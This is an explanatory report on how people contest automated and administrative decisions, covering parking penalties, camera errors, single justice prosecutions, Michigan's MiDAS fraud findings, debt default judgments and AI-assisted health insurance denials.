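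When the government consulted on the idea, 55% of the 406 individuals who answered supported it, but 75% of the 264 organisations opposed it, mainly because they expected more spurious appeals. The council went ahead, according to the BBC's *Royal Borough of Windsor and Maidenhead first to pilot parking discount scheme*. But one council was too small a test. It had planned to count a rise of 1% to 5% in tribunal cases as meeting its target, and motorists there had brought only 154 appeals in 2013–14. A 5% rise would have meant about eight more cases, which could easily happen by chance.

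Raine and colleagues surveyed motorists who had gone no further after the council rejected their objections. When asked to tick every reason that applied, 42.9% said they had not wanted to risk losing the discount, and the same share said they had accepted the council's evidence. One motorist who knew about the tribunal told the researchers, "I didn't want to risk having to pay the full amount." The researchers give the sample as 73 people, but the percentages fit about 28 answers, so 42.9% probably means 12 people. Some of those 12 may also have had weak cases.

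Council records show that people object far more often at the early stages. Devon County Council's *Overturned Penalty Charge Notices (PCNs)* reports 65,500 notices in 2024–25 and 8,397 decisions on informal challenges, or about 13% of notices. The council cancelled 39% of the penalties challenged this way. According to Southend City Council's *Annual parking and enforcement report 2024*, the council cancelled 2,151 penalties after formal objections that year and upheld 929, but motorists took only 54 cases to the tribunal.

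People can usually keep the discount during an informal challenge but risk losing it if they appeal, so the drop between the two stages could occur because the price gap deters them. It could also occur because councils cancel most of the bad penalties early on, or because their explanations persuade people. Comparing councils that renew the discount after a formal rejection with councils that don't would help to separate these causes. Until someone does that, the evidence supports the claim that the discount deters some people, but it doesn't show how many.

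### How many appeal, and how many win

London's tribunal registered 48,484 appeals in 2024–25, equal to about 0.5% of the penalties issued that year. The rate is lower elsewhere in England and Wales. The Traffic Penalty Tribunal's *Annual Appeal Statistics Report 2017 2018* (2020) put it at 0.23%, excluding two river-crossing schemes. The tribunal's *Annual Statistics Report 2016/17* (2018) shows that it never rose above 0.40% in the ten years to March 2017.

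People who do appeal often win. The table uses London figures for 2024–25 and, for the rest of England and Wales, figures from the Traffic Penalty Tribunal's *Annual Report 2025–26* (2026). The overturn rate is the number of appeals allowed divided by the total number allowed or refused, so it excludes settlements and orders to pay.

| Appeals | Allowed | Of which the council did not contest | Refused | Overturn rate |
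|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, all types | 19,625 | 11,105 | 23,569 | 45% |
| London, bus lanes | 759 | 426 | 630 | 55% |
| London, moving traffic | 8,199 | 4,393 | 12,073 | 40% |
| Outside London, all types | 7,152 | 4,831 | 10,029 | 42% |
| Outside London, bus lanes | 1,160 | 866 | 1,650 | 41% |
| Outside London, moving traffic | 531 | 321 | 1,033 | 34% |

Most successful appellants win because the authority does not contest the appeal. When it does, motorists win about 27% of cases in London and 19% elsewhere. The Independent, using a slightly different count, reported that the London success rate fell from 54.9% to 49.4% in a year. London Councils, which represents the boroughs, attributed the fall to better evidence and more careful handling of earlier challenges.

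London's 45% success rate for appeals can't be applied to all penalties. People who appeal have turned down any discount on offer and spent time on the case, so they probably have stronger arguments than those who paid. Successful appeals amount to 0.2% of the penalties issued, but that isn't the error rate either, because nobody independent reviewed the 99.5% that weren't appealed. Measuring the error rate would require checking a random sample of all penalties.

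Even among appeals, the overturn rate depends on new evidence and council policy as well as on whether the original decision was reasonable. Authorities sometimes drop a case because the motorist has produced new evidence, such as proof of having sold the car, so the original decision may have been reasonable. Policy differs even between London boroughs working under the same rules. By lbbspending's count, Hillingdon did not contest 75% of appeals against its penalties, compared with 4% in Greenwich. London Tribunals complains that authorities often give no reason for dropping a case, so other motorists with the same defence learn nothing from it.

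A penalty can be unfair even if an appeal against it is refused. Adjudicators outside London must apply the law to the facts and cannot consider mitigating circumstances. According to the chief adjudicator, Caroline Hamilton, motorists often incur penalties through error or misinformation rather than by disregarding the rules.

### When the camera or its settings are wrong

In 2024 George Han received three tickets in one day for blocking a bus lane on East 79th Street in Manhattan, although Han had parked legally. More tickets followed. Bus-mounted cameras supplied by Hayden AI had recorded the car. NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations* reported that about 3,800 vehicles on two routes were ticketed by mistake, more than 870 of them while legally parked.

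The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the buses, blamed a programming error by Hayden AI for the tickets to legally parked cars. According to OPB's *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers* (2025), about 3,000 other tickets went out during a 60-day period when drivers should have received only warnings. The MTA cancelled the tickets and promised refunds. Hayden AI said it had fixed the errors. Rutgers' *Human review, responsibility should be the ‘core feature’ of AI solutions* mentions reports of similar trouble with bus cameras in Alameda, California.

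The city would not explain how its reviewers had missed hundreds of these mistakes. The photographs may have looked right. If the software has the wrong rule for a stretch of kerb, a car that is there legally will look like an offender in the picture, and the reviewer needs to know the street to spot the problem.

The known errors add up to less than a tenth of one day's camera tickets in New York. But they affect the same people repeatedly, because a wrong setting for a location produces a ticket each time someone parks there.

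Phone use is harder for cameras to judge, since software must interpret what a driver's hand is doing. In the Netherlands in 2023, a camera system mistakenly identified Tim Hansen as being on the phone when he was scratching his head. A person checked the photograph and agreed with the software, and Hansen was fined €380.

Cameras sometimes correctly record breaches of a rule that is itself unlawful. A High Court judge ordered Croydon, in south London, to remove six low-traffic zones after hearing that the council had used them mainly to raise money through £160 penalties. Nine months later, the council had refunded only 8.5% of the money, according to *Perry sitting on £6.5m of drivers’ cash from unlawful LTN fines* (Downes, 2026), an investigation by a local news site. Few people who received one of those penalties could have discovered from the photograph that the rule was unlawful.

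These errors can be corrected only if people have somewhere to contest them. In Miami-Dade County, Florida, drivers accused of illegally passing school buses, based on footage from cameras on the buses, had trouble getting a hearing at all, and the sheriff suspended the programme in 2025.

### Objections that never reached a judge

French drivers have lost the chance to contest fines even after objecting on time and paying the deposit. Their objections went first to an officer of the public prosecutor, who had to check that the paperwork was in order and, if it was, either drop the case or let a judge decide it.

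In *Célice v. France*, the driver denied speeding, paid the deposit and asked for the camera's photograph. The officer rejected the objection, saying it gave no reasons. The authorities then treated the deposit as payment of the fine, which closed the case, so no judge considered whether the accusation was true.

On 8 March 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that France had violated Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair hearing before a court. The officer had gone beyond checking formalities, and the reason given for rejecting the objection was wrong. In the Court's view, this destroyed the essence of the driver's right of access to a court. It found the same violation that day in *Cadène v. France* and *Josseaume v. France*.

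Automated fines, and even deposits, remain lawful under the rulings. In *Schneider v. France* (2009) the Court had accepted the deposit as a way to discourage delaying tactics and keep minor cases from overloading the courts. France's Constitutional Council had already decided in 2010 that drivers must be able to challenge such a rejection before a judge.

English councils have a financial interest in rejecting objections because they keep the penalty income, but owners can appeal a rejection to the tribunal. Outside London, the tribunal declined to register 1,367 appeals in 2025–26 because they came at the wrong time, came from the wrong person or lacked information. It gives people its reasons so that they can correct the problem and try again, which the French officer's decision did not allow.

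### The case for automated fines

The best argument for speed cameras is that they save lives. In a 2010 review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, Wilson and colleagues reported that all 28 studies that measured crashes found fewer near cameras. Fatal and serious crashes fell by 11% to 44%. The reviewers judged the studies to be of moderate quality at best, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. These results provide little evidence about bus-lane cameras, whose main purpose is to keep buses moving.

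Hearings for everyone would be impractical. London's adjudicators decided 43,193 appeals in 2024–25, and hearing every case would have meant about 219 times as many. Because so few people appeal, those who do get a fairly quick decision. Outside London, 22 adjudicators, nearly all part-time, closed 72% of cases within 28 days. A £70 penalty could not pay for much more of a lawyer's time, and an early-payment discount spares councils the cost of chasing people who don't dispute their penalties.

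Cameras also treat drivers more equally than a police officer might, because they record a vehicle whoever is driving it. Ticketing can still be unequal, depending on where authorities put the cameras. In 2022 the news organisation ProPublica found that households in Chicago's majority-Black and majority-Hispanic postcodes received camera tickets at about twice the rate of those in white areas. A flat penalty also takes a larger share of a small income, and the discount does not help someone who cannot pay £35 within 14 days.

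This argument depends little on making people pay more if they object. Councils could keep the discount available while they consider an objection, as many already do in effect at the informal stage, and accept that some people would object only to delay payment.

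## Defaults: what happens to people who do not answer

Early-payment discounts affect people who read a notice and weigh their options, but many people never reply. In some systems, the default outcome decides most cases.

### How silence becomes an outcome

One method is deemed admission, in which the institution treats an unanswered allegation as true. American civil courts generally treat defendants who file no answer as having admitted the facts alleged against them. The claimant can then ask for a default judgment, an enforceable order to pay. If the claim is for a fixed sum, a court clerk can often issue the judgment without a judge examining the evidence.

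When a case is decided from written evidence without a hearing, as in a single justice case, someone still has to find it proved, but usually sees only the accuser's side. Automatic enforcement needs no further decision, and an unanswered parking penalty in England can lead to a visit from bailiffs.

An institution can also use several defaults in a row. One English train company writes to passengers it suspects of fare evasion and asks for a financial settlement. According to the Office of Rail and Road's *Prosecutions*, part of the rail regulator's review of ticket enforcement, the company's system automatically issues a single justice notice if the passenger hasn't replied 21 days after staff reported the offence. The company reviews the case if the passenger settles, explains the circumstances or pleads not guilty. A passenger who ignores both the letter and the notice can therefore be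 convicted without that review.

Common Platform, the courts' digital case management service, makes this possible. One prosecutor brought eight times as many charges in the year it started using the service. The regulator treats this as only some evidence of a link, since other things may have changed that year.

### Why people do not answer

Some people never receive the notice, because they have moved, the inspector wrote down the wrong address or the letter went missing in a shared hallway. Others receive it but don't understand that it is a criminal charge, or are too frightened of official letters to open it. Carers, shift workers and people who are ill may put it aside until the deadline has passed. Some agree with the accusation and see no point in replying.

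Attempts to reply can also fail. One passenger told the regulator that they had 14 days to appeal, but that a recorded message on the appeals line said a reply could take 28 days. They paid £216 to settle.

Several passengers told the regulator that they learned of their prosecution only after being convicted. The regulator could not tell whether the companies had failed to write or whether their letters had been lost or left unread. The Ministry of Justice's *Statistics in development* (2025) explains that courts also lack good data on the age, sex and ethnicity of single justice defendants. Nobody can therefore reliably say which groups lose most by default.

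### How strongly defaults affect choices

Behavioural scientists have studied defaults mainly in settings where people know they have a choice. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan unless they refused. Participation was 86% among those employees, compared with 49% among similar colleagues who had to sign up.

Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies of defaults, covering about 74,000 people. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, enough to raise the share of people ending up with an option from 50% to about 75%. The results varied widely, and some studies found no effect or an effect in the opposite direction. Defaults had a larger effect when people took them as a recommendation or felt that they already owned the default option.

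Later work cast doubt on averages like this one. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined more than 200 studies of nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave the options open, and found an average effect of 0.43. Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2022) replied that journals favour positive results. After correcting for this, they put the average at 0.04, which would move 50% to only about 52%. The corrected evidence was inconclusive for changes to the structure of a choice, the category that includes defaults.

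Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) avoided much of this problem by obtaining the full records of two American units that test nudges for government. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, nudges raised the share of people taking the desired action by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in published academic studies. They attributed about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples. These trials mostly tested letters, emails and reminders, and very few changed a default, so they are a better guide to the effect of rewriting a notice than of changing the consequence of ignoring it.

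None of these averages applies directly to legal notices. Few people see a conviction as a recommendation or feel that they own it, so two of the reasons defaults work well elsewhere don't apply. But many people affected by a legal default never knew they had a choice. Response rates in real legal systems are therefore more useful than laboratory averages.

### The single justice procedure

At least two magistrates must normally try a case in a magistrates' court. The single justice procedure is an exception for minor charges against adults and companies. A magistrate who thinks the procedure is unsuitable can send the case to open court.

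The police bring just over half of the cases, and speeding is the most common offence. According to the Ministry of Justice, courts dealt with 196,456 defendants this way between July and September 2025, 62% of all defendants dealt with in magistrates' courts. Half the cases took 55 days or less from charge to completion, and most finished on the day they reached a magistrate.

The low response that Gibbs described also appears in official figures from June 2025, in which about 74% of defendants entered no plea, 24% pleaded guilty and 2% pleaded not guilty. This silence is hard to read as agreement, because defendants who accept the accusation would normally save a third of the fine by pleading guilty promptly.

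Replying also lets the court set the fine according to income. Magistrates who have no information about income assume a standard weekly figure, so not replying costs people with the least money the most, relative to their income. The sentencing guidelines long set this figure at £440, compared with £120 for people living mainly on benefits. A lower-level speeding fine starts at half a week's income. On those figures, someone on benefits would be fined about £40 after pleading guilty and £220 after not replying, before costs and surcharge.

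Failing to answer can also be an offence. When a camera records a speeding car, the police write to the owner and ask who was driving. Owners who do not answer can face a separate charge, for which the average fine in 2024 was £622, compared with £284 for single justice cases overall. An owner who has moved house can miss both the police letter and the later charge for not answering it.

People convicted without knowing about the case can cancel the proceedings by making a statutory declaration, a formal statement that they were unaware of them. They normally have 21 days from finding out. Defendants can also appeal to the Crown Court without needing permission and have the case heard again. But someone who never learns of the conviction can use neither route.

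Replying doesn't guarantee that the prosecutor will reconsider. The Ministry of Justice's March 2025 *Consultation on the oversight and regulation of private prosecutors* acknowledged that prosecutors had no opportunity to read a defendant's mitigating circumstances before the magistrate decided. The magistrate can refer the case back, but must first notice the problem among many other files.

### The rail convictions

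In 2016 the government allowed train companies to use the procedure for offences under railway byelaws. Several also used it for offences under the Regulation of Railways Act 1889, such as failing to produce a ticket, although the 2016 order did not cover them. Early in 2024 one of these companies, Northern Trains, raised the issue with the Department for Transport.

The chief magistrate, Goldspring (2024), considered six test cases in *Northern Trains Limited v Mark Ballington & Jade Wylie* and recorded that five of the defendants neither appeared nor had a lawyer there. Both companies accepted that the prosecutions were unlawful, so the dispute was over the remedy. The court could have set aside each conviction under its power to correct mistakes, but this would have meant notifying the parties and listing each case. On 15 August 2024 Goldspring instead declared the cases void, as if they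 had never happened, because the companies had no power to bring the charges in this way.

The ruling allowed the remaining prosecutions to be voided. In November, Goldspring declared 28,631 Northern prosecutions and 41 by TransPennine Express void in a two-minute hearing, according to ITV News' *28,000 rail fare evasion prosecutions brought by Northern and Transpennine quashed* (2024). The final total was just over 59,000 cases. In January 2026 the courts service was still writing to people about refunds, and HMCTS's *Train company prosecutions* warned that the service might not be able to trace everyone.

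Goldspring noted that some of the defendants would undoubtedly have been found guilty by the normal route, so the total is better evidence of how well the courts checked the charges than of how many passengers were innocent. The fault was visible from the offence named on each charge, yet magistrates and their legally qualified advisers missed it for years. The Office of Rail and Road made this point when it declined to blame the mistake on poorly trained company staff. Although tens of thousands of defendants had a complete defence to the way they were charged, it was a prosecutor who eventually raised the problem.

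### Reforms since the ruling

The March 2025 consultation asked whether prosecutors should have to contact people before charging them, send a minimum number of letters and read any mitigation. The Magistrates' Association's *Response to Consultation on the Oversight and Regulation of Private Prosecutors* (2025) supported all three. The association favoured the single justice procedure because it is quick, but wanted at least two written reminders before a charge, use of email and text messages, and a system for dealing with returned post. It also suggested taking income information from tax or benefit records, which would remove one of the penalties for not answering.

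Reminders alone may not achieve much. If they raised the response rate by 1.4 percentage points, the average effect DellaVigna and Linos found, about 2,750 more people would reply each quarter and roughly 140,000 still would not. That average covers many kinds of behaviour, so a well-timed text message about a criminal charge could do better. Checking returned post and reading mitigation would help differently, because they make the prosecutor act on information that the defendant may not know is needed.

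The government has been slow to respond to the consultation. On 10 June 2026 the justice minister, Sackman (2026), told Parliament in *Private Prosecutions* that its answer would come "in due course". Rail reform has moved faster. The UK government's *ORR independent review of train operator revenue protection practices* (2026) promised a common framework for rail prosecutions by the end of the year, with shared standards of evidence and rules for settlements. The justice ministry has also been redesigning the notice. The automatic online conviction option would not help defendants who do not answer.

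### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The software compared claimants' reports with employers' wage records and opened a fraud case when they appeared to conflict. Sometimes they appeared to conflict only because the software had spread earnings evenly over a quarter. Someone who earned $6,000 in four weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits for nine weeks would appear to have earned about $460 in every week of the claim. Australia's Robodebt scheme also relied on averaged income.

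MiDAS then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, which asked whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to the money. Claimants had ten days to answer. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. If a claimant didn't answer, or gave an answer that counted against them, MiDAS could issue a finding of fraud without any staff looking at the case.

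The agency demanded repayment, a penalty of four times the amount and 12% interest, and collected the money from wages and tax refunds. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but those who had missed the questionnaire could easily miss the decision too.

In August 2015 the agency stopped letting computers decide fraud cases without staff involvement, and it later re-examined past cases. Its first review covered 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 93% of them. A larger review found that 85% of 40,195 fully automated fraud findings were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had played some part. That is about 44,000 mistaken findings in total. The lower error rate in the second group suggests that staff caught some errors, but the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases.

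Silence is particularly poor evidence of fraud, because fraud depends on what the person intended. An unanswered questionnaire might justify pausing a payment or asking an employer for weekly records, but it doesn't show that the claimant lied.

Claimants sued, and in 2017 the agency settled a federal case by agreeing not to return to fully automated fraud findings. Grant Bauserman, whose tax refunds the agency had seized before it withdrew the finding against him, led a separate class action in state court. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that the claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. That autumn the state agreed to pay $20 million, and a court approved the settlement in 2024, more than ten years after the system began.

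### Default judgments for debt

American debt collectors use defaults on an even larger scale. Companies often buy unpaid accounts cheaply in bulk and sue the debtors in state courts. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2020) estimated that debt cases rose from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, roughly a quarter of all civil cases that year. In the places with usable data, more than 70% ended in a default judgment for the collector, and fewer than 10% of defendants had a lawyer. These are still the standard national estimates, though they are old and states count cases differently. If 70% applied across the country, collectors would have won about 2.8 million cases by default in 2013.

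A default judgment can allow a collector to take money from the defendant's wages or bank account. Some defendants don't respond because they know they owe the debt. But a collector who buys thousands of accounts may have little more than a spreadsheet entry for each, and may have the wrong person or amount. If the defendant doesn't respond, perhaps nobody will ask for the original contract.

Defendants may also have had no chance to respond. In a New York class action, lawyers for the debtors accused a debt buyer, a law firm and a process-serving company of "sewer service", which means throwing away court papers and claiming to have delivered them. According to the records, one server was in two or more places at once on hundreds of occasions. The accused companies settled for $59 million, which led courts to cancel nearly 200,000 judgments.

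New York changed its rules in 2021, and its courts must now mail their own notice to people sued over consumer debts. With a narrow exception, a court cannot enter a default judgment if the notice comes back as undeliverable. Collectors must also supply more evidence of the debt before they can win by default against someone who does not answer.

### Why a system needs some default

Without defaults, anyone could block a decision by not answering. At current rates, about 145,000 single justice cases every three months would have no way to end. Drivers who threw the letter away would avoid the fine that drivers who admitted speeding had to pay. A small business could never collect a debt from a customer who refused to open the post. Defaults are also much older than automation, and English magistrates could convict absent defendants long before 2015.

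This is a good argument for having a default, but it doesn't settle how harsh the default should be or what the institution must check first. When people didn't reply, Michigan could have recovered the overpayments without accusing them of fraud. A court can refuse to enter judgment until the claimant shows that the debt exists. Defendants can't use this requirement to obstruct the case, because only the claimant has to meet it.

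Making defaults easy to reverse is riskier, because some people would falsely claim not to have received a letter in order to gain time. The statutory declaration deals with this by making a knowingly false statement a crime. Reversing a default still burdens prosecutors, who may have to start again months later with witnesses who remember less. That burden is easier to justify when the penalty is a criminal record than when it is a £35 parking charge.

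## Time and effort: why few people appeal

Some people read a decision in time, think it is wrong and would pay no extra penalty for contesting it, yet still let it stand. American health insurance provides some of the best figures on them. If an insurer refuses to pay a $200 bill, the patient owes $200 whether they accept the refusal or appeal and lose. D and F are both $200, so there is no price gap, and the contest threshold reduces to c/F, the cost of contesting as a share of the amount at stake. If an appeal takes $100 worth of time, appealing the $200 bill is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 50%. For a $10,000 hospital bill, the threshold is 1%.

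### What the effort consists of

*Administrative Burden* (2018), by the public policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, describes three kinds of burden people face when they deal with the state. Learning costs are the time and trouble of finding out that a right exists and how to use it. Compliance costs include filling in forms, gathering documents and travelling. Psychological costs include stress, shame and a sense of having no control. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls excessive friction of this kind "sludge", and applies the word to companies too, such as one that lets customers subscribe with a click but makes them telephone to cancel. Some burdens can be worthwhile, such as a request for proof of identity that prevents fraud.

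Many patients never learn that they can appeal. In a 2023 survey by KFF, a health policy research organisation, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to take a dispute with their insurer to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure. Among people with marketplace plans, the individual policies sold under the Affordable Care Act, 34% knew they had this right, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026).

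Patients who know they can appeal need the denial letter, the plan's terms, their medical records and often a letter from a doctor. Federal rules generally give insurers 30 days to decide an appeal about treatment the patient has not yet had and 60 days for treatment already received, with a faster route for urgent cases. Patients who put off treatment until the decision may be in pain in the meantime, unless they can find the money to go ahead without it.

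Travel adds to the time and effort in rural areas. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, drives two and a half hours each way for injections to treat back pain. On a trip in February 2026, he learned that the procedure now needed advance approval, and he had to return about a month later. He spent ten hours on the road for one injection, according to *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026). The clinic then asked him to make a third visit to fill in a form, and he didn't go.

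### Who gives up when effort rises

Comparing people who appeal with people who don't cannot isolate the effect of effort, because their cases probably differ in strength. Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li found a better test in *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), which studied the closure of many local Social Security Administration offices, where staff help people apply for disability benefits. They compared areas that had just lost an office with areas that would lose one later. Because all these areas eventually lost an office, they were more alike than areas with and without closures would have been.

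After a closure, applications in the surrounding area fell by 10%, but the number of people receiving disability benefits fell by 16%. For example, an area with 1,000 applicants, 500 of them successful, would have 900 applicants after a closure, 420 of them successful. If the closure did not reduce the chances of those who still applied, 80 of the 100 who gave up would have received benefits, compared with half of all applicants before the closure. The closures may also have led people to submit weaker paperwork, which would explain part of the difference.

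The largest falls were among people with little education and people with moderately severe conditions. Longer queues at the remaining offices seemed to matter more than longer journeys. The study covers first applications, but an appeal requires similar work, often from someone who has just received a refusal.

### How many insurance denials people appeal

The table compares three kinds of American health insurance. Medicare is the government programme for people aged 65 or older and people with disabilities. Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative, often require prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must approve treatment in advance. The Medicare figures come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026).

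| Type of decision | Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals overturned, at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace plans, bills from in-network providers, 2024 | About 85 million | 0.3% | 34–37% |
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorisation, 2024 | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Traditional Medicare, prior authorisation, 2022 | 72,029 | 6.4% | 28.7% |

The marketplace overturn rate is a range because KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of appealed denials, while its published counts imply 63%. In 2024, marketplace customers took at least 5,881 cases to an outside reviewer, only about 4% of the appeals they had lost.

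The marketplace figures cover bills for treatment patients have already received, and a doctor's office can often correct a billing mistake and resubmit the claim without a formal appeal. Insurers classed a quarter of their reasons for denial as administrative. A Medicare Advantage denial can prevent treatment, so doctors and patients have more reason to contest it.

A low contest rate combined with a high overturn rate is a warning sign. In Medicare Advantage, appeals reversed about 9% of all denials and confirmed about 2%. The other 88.5% were not tested on appeal. The share of denials that should have been reversed could therefore be anywhere from 9%, if all the untested denials were right, to 98%, if all of them were wrong. Narrowing that range would require other data.

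As with traffic penalties, new evidence may explain some reversals. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked documents. The overturn rate ranges from 51% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. An insurer that reverses nearly every appealed denial has a problem with either its decisions or how it asks for evidence, and patients wait longer in both cases.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

Critics argue that insurers can use software to deny care cheaply and rely on most patients not to appeal. The best-known case concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how much further care a patient leaving hospital will need by comparing them with similar patients. UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, owns naviHealth, which makes the program.

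Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. This account comes from *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) by Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices. Lokken's estate and other customers are suing UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota.

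The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors, threatened to dismiss staff who departed from the tool's estimates, and knew that over 90% of denials were reversed on appeal. Potter explains that the 90% figure, which people often repeat as an error rate, covers only the denials patients challenged, and that according to the complaint only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, fewer than two patients in 1,000 won a reversal.

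The customers also allege that UnitedHealth sent a new denial as soon as a patient won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that reached the last stages of the four-level appeal process so that none could go to court. If that is true, patients have to appeal again every few days, and each win covers only a little more care.

Courts normally require Medicare patients to complete the whole appeal process before suing, and none of these customers had. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim excused them from this requirement, reasoning that the alleged tactics made appeals futile and that later payment could not repair the harm to people who went without care. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) assumed the allegations were true, as courts do at this stage of a case, so the ruling doesn't establish that UnitedHealth used any of these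 tactics.

Federal law ruled out five of the seven claims. The remaining two are for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith implied in contracts. They depend on UnitedHealth's promise to customers that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions about their care.

UnitedHealth at first denied any use of nH Predict. By early 2026 it accepted that it had used the program since July 2019, but denied that the program made coverage decisions. In its *Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota left that question for later and required UnitedHealth to produce documents on how the program works and how the company rewarded and disciplined staff, but not the source code. The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict.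 The timing supports the customers' account, but the company's other policies may have changed too.

No court has yet decided whether the program replaced doctors' judgement. The customers have until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status, and *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. In August, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the rates it files with regulators. The customers replied in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that the request came more than a year after the deadline.

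### Medicare's AI pilot

Curry made the extra journey because of the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model (WISeR), which the government launched in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Traditional Medicare had rarely required prior authorisation, but WISeR requires it for 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or waste. Private companies use AI to help review the requests.

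A human clinician must review every denial. According to Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, the companies earn a share of the spending they avert but lose the payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. The loss of payment is a safeguard only when someone appeals. Medicare's rules do not allow an appeal against an advance refusal. The doctor can resubmit the request, or provide the treatment and appeal once Medicare refuses the bill. If appeals happened and succeeded as often as they did in traditional Medicare in 2022, companies would lose their payment for fewer than 2% of denials.

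Medicare can also cut a company's payments for poor work, but low quality scores reduce payments by only 5–10%, according to programme records that EFF, a digital rights group, sued to obtain. The same records show that two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. In Texas, reviewers approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after physicians looked at the refusals, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Physicians therefore reversed more than half of the initial refusals.

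Some people had not received a decision they could contest. In February, Medicare told the New Jersey company that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three days. It told the Arizona company that no letters had gone out. In Washington, Virtix sent some letters that were blank or incomplete. The companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start. Hanson notes that this correspondence does not show that patients lost care they needed.

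The first study of WISeR, Medicare's prior-authorization pilot, found an immediate drop in use of the affected services, according to Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The government could count this as a success if the care was wasteful, but the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* acknowledges that the study cannot determine whether patients needed the care they went without.

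WISeR is due to run until the end of 2031, but its future is uncertain. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal. *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the vote split along party lines. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot, but Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that left it running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, which gives the pilot's opponents another chance to stop it.

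### Making an appeal easier

Simpler paperwork can get more people to claim what they are owed. Saurabh Bhargava and Dayanand Manoli (2015) sent new letters to 35,050 American taxpayers who had not claimed a tax credit after an earlier notice. A simpler letter and a clear statement of the likely payment each led more people to claim, but attempts to reduce the stigma of claiming did not.

Offering people help with an application can raise enrollment more than information alone. Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo (2019) studied about 30,000 older people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for food assistance but did not receive it. Over nine months, 6% of those who received no intervention enrolled, compared with 11% of those given information and 18% of those given information and offered help applying.

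Help may matter less to people who have already decided to appeal. James Greiner and Cassandra Wolos Pattanayak (2012) randomly offered free representation by Harvard law students to people appealing over unemployment benefits. The offer did not measurably improve their chances of winning, and it delayed their cases. But these people had already asked a legal aid office for help, so the experiment excluded anyone who had given up earlier.

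Fight Health Insurance, a free service created by the software engineer Holden Karau, and the start-up Counterforce Health now use AI to draft appeals from patients' denial letters. Patients still have to know that an appeal is possible, check the draft for mistakes and wait for an answer.

There is little evidence of how much tools that draft appeals help, and success rates published by their developers would not show this. In 2016 the founder of DoNotPay, a chatbot that drafted objections to parking tickets, said it had overturned 160,000 of 250,000 tickets (64%), but authorities would have cancelled some of those anyway. The Federal Trade Commission later accused DoNotPay of advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a lawyer's, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. For insurance appeals, the usual success rate matters even more because it varies by type of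 plan. If a tool's users won 70% of their appeals, that would be a good result for marketplace plans but a poor one for Medicare Advantage. A fair test would offer the tool to a random half of patients with new denials, then compare how many in each half end up with the treatment or payment.

Making appeals easier will also give reviewers more work. If marketplace customers appealed 3% of denials instead of 0.3%, insurers would have to decide about 2.5 million appeals a year instead of 263,000.

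### Does effort filter out weak claims?

Some economists defend requiring some effort to appeal because it discourages people who expect to lose. The contest threshold partly supports this view. If two patients have the same bill and would need the same time and effort to appeal, the one with the weaker case gives up first. Reviewers can then spend their time on stronger cases.

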